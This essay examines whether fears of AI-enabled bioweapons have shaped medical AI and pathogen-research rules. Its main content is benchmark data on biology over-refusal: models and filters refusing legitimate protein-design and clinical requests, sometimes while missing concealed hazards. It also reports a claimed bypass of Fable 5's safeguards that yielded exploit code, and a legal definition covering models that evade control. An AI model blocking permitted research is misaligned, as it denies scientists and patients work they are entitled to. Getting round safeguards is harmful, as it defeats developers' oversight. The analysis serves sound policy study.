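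Warnings about AI and bioweapons had grown louder for three years, yet NIAID, the agency that had gained most from the fear of anthrax, was turning away from biodefence. In a January 2026 commentary, Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, and his colleagues wrote that NIAID would concentrate on the infectious diseases that affect Americans most now, and on allergies and autoimmune disease. In this case officials were using the needs of present patients as a reason to spend less on preparing for a future catastrophe, which is the reverse of what the crowding-out claim predicts.

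Patients may not gain much from the change, however. HIV research, which receives $1.5 billion a year from NIAID, is also likely to lose priority, although many Americans live with the virus. The NIH as a whole has lost about a fifth of its staff to layoffs and resignations since January 2025, which affects research on cancer as well as anthrax. Cuts this large could easily hide a small effect of framing in either direction. A critic would have to rule them out before blaming talk of bioweapons for a medical field's loss of funding since 2025.

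## Whether talk of catastrophe changes the rules for medical AI and pathogen research

A bad rule can harm patients more than a lost grant can, because it restricts everyone it covers and may last for decades. If fear of engineered pandemics has influenced the rules for medicine, the rules themselves should contain some evidence of it, since most state who must comply and what harm they are meant to prevent. Because stated reasons are not always the real ones, it also helps to know what prompted a rule and whether it became stricter as the warnings intensified.

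### Europe's rules for medical devices

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and puts many of its duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. A medical device that relies on AI is high-risk if an outside body has to check it before sale, which is true of most software that helps doctors diagnose disease or choose treatment. The Act also lists high-risk uses that device law may not cover, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency and setting the price of health insurance. Developers of all these systems will have to assess risks, examine their training data for bias, keep records, let a person oversee the system, and show that it is accurate and secure.

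None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

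The same regulation lists the dangers that the high-risk duties address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, lack of transparency, and tampering with the software by third parties. These are the dangers of a faulty medical device, and the hospital program that underestimated how ill Black patients were is a good example of bias. The European Commission had also included medical devices in its original proposal in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

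The AI Act's preamble mentions that the most capable general-purpose models might make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, but the resulting duties fall on the companies that build those models. The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, so the high-risk duties don't apply to a protein-design model that scientists use only in the laboratory.

Device manufacturers do object to the Act, but they complain more about duplicate regulation than about alarmism. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents them, wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through existing device law instead of under two laws. In May 2026, after what the group calls sustained pressure from Germany, legislators gave that treatment to industrial machinery but not to medical devices. Device makers got a smaller concession. The Commission can limit overlapping AI Act duties where device law already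 protects patients at least as well, and it has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission add specific ones later. The proposal is part of a wider reform of device law. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on that reform, according to the German report *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in Pharmazeutische Zeitung.

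Europe's rules for clinical AI therefore have no link to fears of bioweapons. They address other harms and predate those fears, and legislators postponed the rules while warnings about bioweapons were intensifying.

### American rules on software, therapy and insurance

In January 2026 the FDA also issued two guidance documents that eased its oversight of wellness devices and of software that supports doctors' decisions. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes the change as a move to encourage the use of AI. The FDA's commissioner said the new guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentions AI, and that the agency issued both without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

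The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess these devices' risks, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Under the paper's approach, the agency would consider how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A tool that gives patients general information would thus rank well below one that can order treatment in terms of risk.

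The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include device makers, supports this approach but warns that a poorly calibrated version could delay patients' access to useful tools. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency hopes to finish its guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. That guidance may be demanding, but the paper's measure of danger is a wrong output, which is unrelated to weapons.

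Some states have gone further than the FDA. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may still use AI for administrative work. The legislature wanted to protect people from unqualified providers, including AI systems. Nevada passed a similar law the same year. California has barred health insurers since January 2025 from letting software alone decide that care is medically unnecessary. A doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision, and any software the insurer uses must consider the patient's own history and not discriminate.

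These state laws restrict medical AI more directly than any American law about bioweapons does. They may also do harm, for example if someone in Illinois who cannot afford a therapist loses a chatbot that would have helped. But the laws respond to bad advice and wrongful denials of care, which are the concerns of people who put present harms first. Talk of catastrophe may have made some legislators more willing to regulate AI of any kind, but the laws' requirements show no sign of it.

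### How California and New York define a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a clear case of catastrophic-risk framing in law. It applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also come about in one of these ways:

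- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harm from information that was already public in much the same form. This is close to the idea of uplift.

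New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, began with a higher threshold. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 concerned "critical harm", defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amended act uses much the same definition of catastrophe as SB 53.

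Alarm about catastrophe clearly shaped both laws, but neither requires a company to refuse biology questions or to keep a model from doctors. California requires large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, and large ones face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Hospitals and drug companies that use a frontier model have none of these duties.

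Specialised biological models are also far too small to be covered. Evo 2, the model behind the designed phages, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fiftieth of California's threshold. A drug company that further trained an open-weight frontier model might be a harder case, because California includes the computation used for the original training in the total.

An indirect effect on medicine is plausible. A company that has promised strict biology filters in its published plan must follow the plan or change it, and California requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change. That could make managers slower to relax a filter that blocks too much, but it could equally make them careful not to promise strict filters. No study has yet measured either effect.

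The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, does not bind medical developers either, because its commitments are voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Google and Nvidia both build biological models, so the audits might cover some of their medical research, but other drug developers and hospitals have made no commitments under the accord.

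### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The US government went much further on 12 June 2026, when it restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after their release. Critics who had long accused the company of exaggerating the dangers of AI saw this as the natural result of its own warnings. If they were right, it would be the best example so far of alarm causing the government to restrict a tool that scientists use.

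*Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a *New York Times* account published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that officials telephoned Anthropic on a Friday afternoon and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A few hours later the government imposed export controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company would need a special licence to distribute the models abroad or share them with anyone who was not an American citizen, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

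Anthropic says the directive did not explain the national security concern, but that the government told the company it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The evidence described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concerned software, not biology. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how someone could exploit one.

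This was not necessarily dangerous. Several officials told the newspaper that Amazon's document was misleading, because OpenAI's best model could do the same things. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its report agrees with the officials' account. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the research, said the method was not really a bypass.

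David Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Eight months later, after leaving the White House, he called the company reckless for releasing Fable 5 and said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns.

Anthropic's warnings about cyberattacks may still have played some part in the order. The company had earlier released a Mythos model to only a few organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which had caused widespread concern. Officials who had heard this were perhaps quicker to believe that a gap in the safeguards was an emergency. But the government had also been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, and a message from Amazon's chief executive reportedly had the most influence. Nothing in the public record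 connects the order to warnings about biological weapons.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, which could annoy biologists who write code to analyse their data.

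The 19-day suspension probably did little harm to medicine, since Anthropic was already blocking almost all biology questions on Fable 5 and people could use other models. A permanent order would have been much worse for laboratories, because the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including permanent residents, and a great many of them work in American biomedical research.

### Gain-of-function research

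Fear of catastrophe has restricted research on dangerous pathogens more than it has any medical software, and the restrictions began long before chatbots. In 2011 two research teams showed they could make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals.

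AI played no part in the pause or the decisions that followed. The pause stopped 21 projects. The NIH later exempted ten, half of which concerned MERS, a disease with no approved vaccine. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a system for reviewing such proposals individually.

AI had no visible part in the next round either. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices from May and June 2025 about terminating or suspending such work. In July 2025 NIH suspended dozens of projects, many of them on tuberculosis, which kills more people than any other infectious disease. To learn how the bacterium resists a drug, scientists may have to study or create resistant strains, which can look like making a pathogen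 more dangerous.

These suspensions were separate from much larger cuts made at about the same time. According to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review, the NIH ended more than 2,500 grants, worth at least $3.2 billion, between March and June 2025, and judges have ordered it to reverse some of those decisions. The grants covered many fields, so the total doesn't measure how much funding was lost because of fear of pathogens.

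The lasting rules came in July 2026 with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that either seeks any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. These outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment or escape immunity, and reviving an extinct pathogen. A footnote extends the ban to mirror organisms.

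Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead if an independent body finds that it falls outside the ban. That review should take no more than 90 days. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also bans funding for research in countries of concern. An official working group will consider whether to regulate privately funded research.

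AI appears in only one paragraph of the policy. Federally funded scientists may design even novel biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". The ban applies once they propose to make something dangerous. The White House will also convene a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together. Fear of AI probably didn't drive the policy, since it exempts the part of the work that AI does.

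Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration had warned a year earlier that AI could help people synthesise harmful pathogens, so officials had the danger in mind. But it also places the policy in the continuing dispute over whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the policy as a way to protect Americans from gain-of-function research itself.

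The effect on medicine depends on how officials apply the definitions. The policy permits work on essential medical products and on defences against biological weapons. The American Society for Microbiology, whose members would have to follow the rules, thinks the banned categories are so broad that they will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, who would prefer to invest in safer laboratories and training. A scientist who risks five years without funding may avoid borderline experiments that the rules would have allowed.

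Alarm has led to restrictions on pathogen research, but that alarm was about laboratory accidents and foreign laboratories. So far, the only addition to the rules because of AI is a monitoring group.

### What security rules cost anthrax research

The best measurement of the downsides of such rules comes from the years after the anthrax letters. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 tightened control over "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories that held them had to register and improve their security, and their staff had to pass background checks. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman (who later tested a chatbot for an AI company) that rules like these might hinder research on treatments and vaccines and so leave people more vulnerable.

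A team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University looked for the damage in the scientific literature and published its results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. It compared the number of papers published per million dollars of American funding before and after 2002. For comparison, it did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. The figures in the first two columns below come from CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010), and those in the last column are calculated from them.

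| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times as high |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times as high |
| *Klebsiella* (not a select agent) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times as high |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the new laws cannot explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. If the cost per paper for those two would otherwise have risen as much as it did for *Klebsiella*, the extra increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. On a fixed budget, that would mean roughly 73 percent fewer anthrax papers and 34 percent fewer Ebola papers.

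Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the laws' effect on research. The laws coincided with a large increase in biodefence funding, while *Klebsiella* research had no comparable increase. When a field's budget grows that fast, some of the money goes on new buildings, equipment and product development, which produce few papers, and any resulting papers may take years to appear. The team could not match individual grants to papers, but it still concluded that efficiency had fallen sharply after the laws passed.

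Research on both select agents still grew. More papers appeared each year, more scientists wrote them, and new researchers kept entering the field. The Scientist's headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, fits the cost figures but not this growth. The team had expected a few institutions to become gatekeepers, but that did not happen. Authors did leave the field faster than before, a change the team did not see among *Klebsiella* researchers. American scientists also wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues on anthrax work that did not use live, virulent bacteria, but more on Ebola.

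The government funded this research generously while making it harder to do, so the growth doesn't show what happens when rules come without funding. A rule that made scientists register and pass checks before using a sensitive biological model could add a similar cost per paper, with no new funding to offset it. The July 2026 policy on pathogens is closer to that case. It adds reviews, certifications and penalties while the NIH has been losing staff and its institute for infectious diseases has been moving away from biodefence.

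## What safeguards on general-purpose models cost doctors and researchers

Anthropic chose to block biology questions on Claude Fable 5 when it released the model in June 2026, though no law required it to. Until the company revised the filter in August, even patients' and students' questions usually went to a weaker model. The case is unusually well documented because Anthropic has explained how the filter works and why it was so strict at first.

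### How a safety classifier decides

Every request to Fable 5 goes through a safety classifier, a smaller AI system trained to detect restricted biology tasks and harmful answers. Anthropic writes rules about what to block and allow, which it calls a constitution, then trains the classifier on examples based on these rules and tests it. When the classifier flags something, Fable 5 does not answer, and the question goes to a less capable Claude model. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, according to HLTH (2026). By August it was Opus 5.

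No classifier sorts every request correctly. Someone who asks how to grow a virus may want to make a vaccine or a weapon, and an attacker can make a dangerous request look like ordinary research. Anthropic therefore also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but resemble restricted ones, which it calls the safety margin. With a wide margin, an attacker has to disguise a request very well to get it through, but the classifier also blocks many more honest users.

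When a classifier blocks a harmless request, engineers call the error a false positive. When it lets a dangerous request through, they call the error a false negative, or miss. Making an existing classifier stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a company has to build a better classifier. The invented numbers below compare these two approaches for 100,000 biology requests, 20 of them dangerous.

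| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, wide margin | 60,000 | 0 |
| Original, narrow margin | 9,000 | 6 |
| Retrained, narrow margin | 9,000 | 1 |

Even in the last row, the classifier blocks more than 470 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops, because dangerous requests are so rare.

### What changed in August

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic reported that in its own tests a new classifier had cut biology-related reroutings by about 85 percent. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about laboratory results, symptoms and biology coursework, and gives healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. It still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to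 Opus 5.

The 85 percent figure would fit either the second or the third row of the table. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. It also says it checked that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful content. But the announcement gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

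The figure also shows little about research. Everyday health questions probably far outnumber questions about protein design, so reroutings could fall by 85 percent even if Fable 5 answered no more virologists than before. Some doctors may still have trouble too, because a clinical question about a poisoned patient is also a question about toxicology.

The original filter affected everyday users for only about 40 days of service, because the government's June order had taken the model offline for almost three weeks. For professional biologists, the restriction has lasted much longer, and later versions also have one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, and reports only Mythos's protein-design score because Fable's safeguards intervene in that task.

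### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic's first reason is the danger of misuse. It says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and it cites the US intelligence agencies' judgment, in their 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Skilled scientists in such a programme would know how to make a request look routine, so they could easily get past a classifier that accepted any plausible explanation.

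The second reason, according to Anthropic, is that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, for programmers as well as biologists. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 got the same model they would have had if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. Compared with a delay, the broad filter did biologists little harm beyond annoying them, and it let everyone else use a stronger model sooner.

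The filter looks worse compared with a release that had a precise classifier from the start. Anthropic chose the release date and could perhaps have begun work on the classifier sooner. Some questions may also have been blocked twice, once by the filter and once by Opus 4.8's own strict biology safeguards.

Critics also objected to how Anthropic presented the model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the company claimed a big lead over other platforms in drug discovery and scientific research. AI researchers protested when it emerged that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. People using Mythos 5 did the drug-discovery work that HLTH describes. Mythos 5 has the same underlying design as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards in some research settings, and only selected biology researchers and partners in an Anthropic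 security programme could use it.

Anthropic later published its own results from a mixture of Mythos and Opus models. *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that the company's most capable model was blocking life-science research tasks at the time, and promises an access programme. Anthropic could therefore show what its best models did for biology while most biologists could not use them for that work. The restriction is consistent with a sincere fear of misuse, but it also gives the company a head start in a field where it hopes to sell its products.

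### Nineteen models and the same requests

Other general-purpose models also refuse biology questions, and in 2026 three research groups published tests of how often they refuse. None of the figures below is for Fable 5.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 requests for help with designing or analysing proteins. The requests come in sets of three that share a task but differ in target. In one set, the task is to help design a protein that binds tightly to an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on the US list of select agents. The researchers put each request to each model five times in May 2026, and other AI models classified the answers.

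The table shows the percentage of answers that were strict refusals, in which the model declined or deflected the task. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent on identical requests.

| Model | Ordinary human target | Borderline target | Dual-use target | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 94.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
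| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 65.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 have similar overall refusal rates, but a high refusal rate does not mean that a model distinguishes risky requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measure this by subtracting a model's refusal rate for ordinary targets from its rate for dual-use targets. Grok 4.20 has the largest gap, at about 79 percentage points. The gap for Opus 4.7 is only 23 points because it refuses so many requests about ordinary human proteins.

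Opus 4.7 also shows that a company can make a model refuse more requests without making it safer, at least on this test. It refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them about ordinary human targets. It could not improve on the dual-use requests because Opus 4.6 already refused them all.

Refusal rates also varied widely by task. When the target was an ordinary human protein, the four Claude models refused 10 percent of requests to predict a structure but 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme. Nearly all of Claude's refusals cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests that a filter was applying a few standard responses rather than evaluating each request.

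But the subtraction treats every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though the requests describe legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds tightly to a toxin might become an antidote. A model that refuses all such requests hinders legitimate research, yet the score counts those refusals as successes. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful requests with no defensive or medical purpose. The Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 refused them every time, while three other models refused them only about 1 percent of the time.

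The researchers have an interest in more permissive models because they work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and say they have run into inconsistent refusals in practice. But most of their prompts and code are public, except for the harmful requests, so other researchers can check the main results.

### Whether caution has to cost usefulness

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests models on both legitimate and dangerous requests, because using only legitimate ones would favour a model with no safeguards and using only dangerous ones would favour a model that never answers. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 questions, and the team put each question to 52 models ten times. Models should refuse 398 of the questions when they come from the general public, and answer the other 144. Some of the 144 are plain biology, and others ask for harmless or widely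 known information about alarming subjects, such as biosafety.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent of the questions it should have refused, more than any other model, but it also answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless questions, fewer than any other. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered almost everything and refused only 5.6 percent of the questions it should have refused. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions, so excessive refusal was mainly a problem with Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models.

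A later result suggests that companies can make their services much more cautious with little effect on harmless use, despite the trade-off these extremes imply. When Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July 2026, its refusal rate on the first group had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while its answers to harmless questions had changed by no more than about two percentage points. Nearly all its refusals now came from a filter outside the model.

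The trade-off appears among the strictest models. The only models that refused more than 90 percent of the first group of questions were Claude models. Most of these answered over 85 percent of the second group, but none reached 90 percent. The questions that the two most extreme models wrongly refused were concentrated in subjects close to the boundary.

Strict safeguards also left one large gap. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one high-risk subject, whose name Marshall and colleagues withheld. Even the four strictest Claude models answered up to 83 percent of the questions on it. The same models refused harmless questions elsewhere, so the problem was partly that their safeguards targeted the wrong questions. Anthropic could close the gap by widening the filter for that subject, which need not affect most doctors or biologists.

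The two benchmarks produced very different results for Kimi K2.6. It refused almost everything in RefusalBench but less than 30 percent of the questions it should have refused in BioTIER, which are generally more dangerous. Differences in the tasks can hardly explain why it refused less often when the questions were more dangerous. How one of the teams accessed the model or scored its answers may have affected the result, so the 94.6 percent at the top of RefusalBench's range deserves less trust than the lower figures. A company can also change a filter at any time. GPT-5.5's refusal rate in BioTIER fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent between May and July.

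*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on longer tasks that require inspecting data files. Its co-authors include Jens Kuhn, the bioweapons expert who reviewed chatbot transcripts for The New York Times. The team adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 that conceal a hazard. One routine task asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. One task with a hidden hazard asks for help producing an unnamed protein, which the agent can identify as toxic only by examining the attached file.

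Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazards. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazards (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters were responding mostly to words such as "pathogen" and not to the biology in the files.

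This is the clearest evidence that a safeguard can be both inconvenient and ineffective. But the test was built to expose this weakness, since the routine tasks contain many alarming words and the concealed ones avoid them. Real attackers would not always be so careful about their wording. The team claims only that journals had accepted work similar to the routine tasks, not that every one of those tasks is perfectly safe.

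Most refusals came from the company's filter before the model had considered the task. The filter blocked 40 percent of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4 percent. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was dangerous instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised somewhat more of the hidden hazards (between 14.5 and 19.6 percent, compared with 13 percent). The filters left few cases to study, so this only hints that examining the biology would work better than screening the words.

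The strictest models refuse more legitimate requests than safety requires. Companies could prevent many of these refusals by making their filters more precise, but not all of them, because some useful answers are also dangerous.

### Accounts from researchers

Among those who reported being blocked was a researcher working on a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral disease that occurs mainly in West Africa and can cause severe bleeding. The virus is on the US list of select agents, a category in which the Claude models refused every protein-design request in RefusalBench. Those refusals make the account easy to believe, though they do not show how long the work was held up.

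Vaccine research is hard for any filter to handle because, as Anthropic points out, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

Another complaint came from Brazil. These individual accounts cannot show how common the problem is, because people who get the answer they wanted rarely write about it. Any attacks that filters stop are even harder to count, because the attacker is unlikely to complain in public and the company may never know.

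The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Claude had blocked American disease-control researchers during an outbreak of hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. This is the most troubling of the accounts because an outbreak continues while a company adjusts its filter, and government disease investigators ought to be among the easiest users to verify. But the researchers would also have had colleagues, journals and other software to turn to, so the block did not necessarily slow the response. The case is a better argument for arranging access before an emergency than for removing the filter for everyone.

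The same newspaper described pressure in the opposite direction at OpenAI, where a wish not to obstruct health researchers reportedly weighed against refusals. If so, complaints about blocked research can influence a company's safeguards, and a company that yields to them too readily may let its models answer dangerous questions.

The benchmarks fit that report only in part. GPT-5.5 refused fewer dangerous or dual-use questions in July than in May, which is consistent with a decision to relax its safeguards, but the test doesn't show why the rate changed. In RefusalBench, however, GPT-5.5 had refused well over half of the requests about ordinary human proteins, so researchers who used it to design proteins were often obstructed, whatever OpenAI's managers wanted.

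### Who gets trusted access

A classifier that uses only the text of a request has to treat an honest researcher and an attacker alike when they type the same words. Trusted access adds information about who is asking. A company verifies certain researchers or institutions, then loosens its filters for them but not for the public.

Marshall and colleagues designed BioTIER with these costs in mind. Of its 398 questions that models should refuse by default, they think verified scientists should get answers to the 149 about dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses. The other 249 concern the narrow set of subjects most likely to help someone cause a catastrophe. They would give those answers only to specially vetted biosecurity researchers who need to test the models.

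Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Researchers can apply, but the company describes those it admits to Mythos 5.2 as vetted organisations.

On 27 August, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life scientists and had enrolled its first participants, but it did not say how many. The same announcement offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions, which are separate from this trusted-access programme. Biologists and chemists who take up the subscription offer are still limited to Opus models. The head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit institute has to apply for the subscriptions and can then add other members.

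Looser filters may help many laboratories more than a stronger model would. In Anthropic's own test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards removed, scored 82.6 percent. On a broader test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. The safeguards made little difference on that mix of tasks, but they can prevent a protein designer from using the model at all.

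Anthropic stores users' data for 30 days by default, including data from customers approved to use Mythos. This may deter a drug company with secret molecules or a hospital with patients' records. Anthropic is developing a way to monitor for misuse using data that customers store themselves. Until that is ready, it allows some cybersecurity customers to keep an existing exemption, but mentions no such exemption for life scientists.

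OpenAI has several access arrangements, including the approval it requires for GPT-Rosalind. For trusted access in the life sciences and trusted access to biology research, it requires applicants to verify their identity, show that they belong to an organisation and are authorised to apply on its behalf, and describe their plans.

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program gives free API access to GPT-Rosalind for defensive and public-health work. Researchers, public-health teams and what OpenAI calls mission-driven organisations can apply. A team that already has a working application must explain how it would make society more resilient.

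OpenAI also runs a *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company. It considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

Neither company appears to have published how many scientists it has admitted, how many it has turned down, or how long approval takes. The published conditions suggest who will have the most difficulty getting approved. Independent researchers and staff of new companies may lack an established organisation to vouch for them. Students depend on a supervisor or university to apply. A hospital doctor treating an unusual infection may not count as a researcher.

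Access may also depend on a researcher's country. The scientists closest to Lassa fever work in West Africa, where institutes are less likely than a large Boston university to have a contract with an American AI company. If trusted access reaches only well-known institutions, it could widen the gap between laboratories that already have good tools and those that do not. Anthropic and OpenAI could help by accepting verification from local public-health agencies or research funders, although each additional verifier would give attackers another organization to deceive.

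### What nobody has measured

No study has yet measured how much these safeguards have hindered research. RefusalBench, BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal count refusals, but the effect of a refusal can vary widely. One scientist may reword the question in half a minute, accept the weaker model's answer, ask a colleague, or turn to an open-weight model, while another may abandon an experiment that would have led to a treatment.

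Refusals probably do more harm when an AI agent runs a whole project than when it answers a single question. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step can stop the project, and cite an earlier test in which three of six models refused every task that used protein-design tools. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a filter has a 5 percent chance of blocking each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 go through is about 36 percent (0.95^20), so the filter would interrupt almost two-thirds of such projects.

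The trusted-access programmes offer a way to measure the loss. If a company cannot admit every suitable laboratory at once, it could choose the first group by lottery and admit the rest six months later. Independent researchers would compare how many experiments the two groups completed, how much time they spent on each project and how often they abandoned work. The comparison would miss laboratories that never applied, and six months is too short to count new medicines. But it would give the first measured estimate of the share of medical research that a filter delays, which was assumed in the earlier worked example.

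## Open or restricted release of biological models and data

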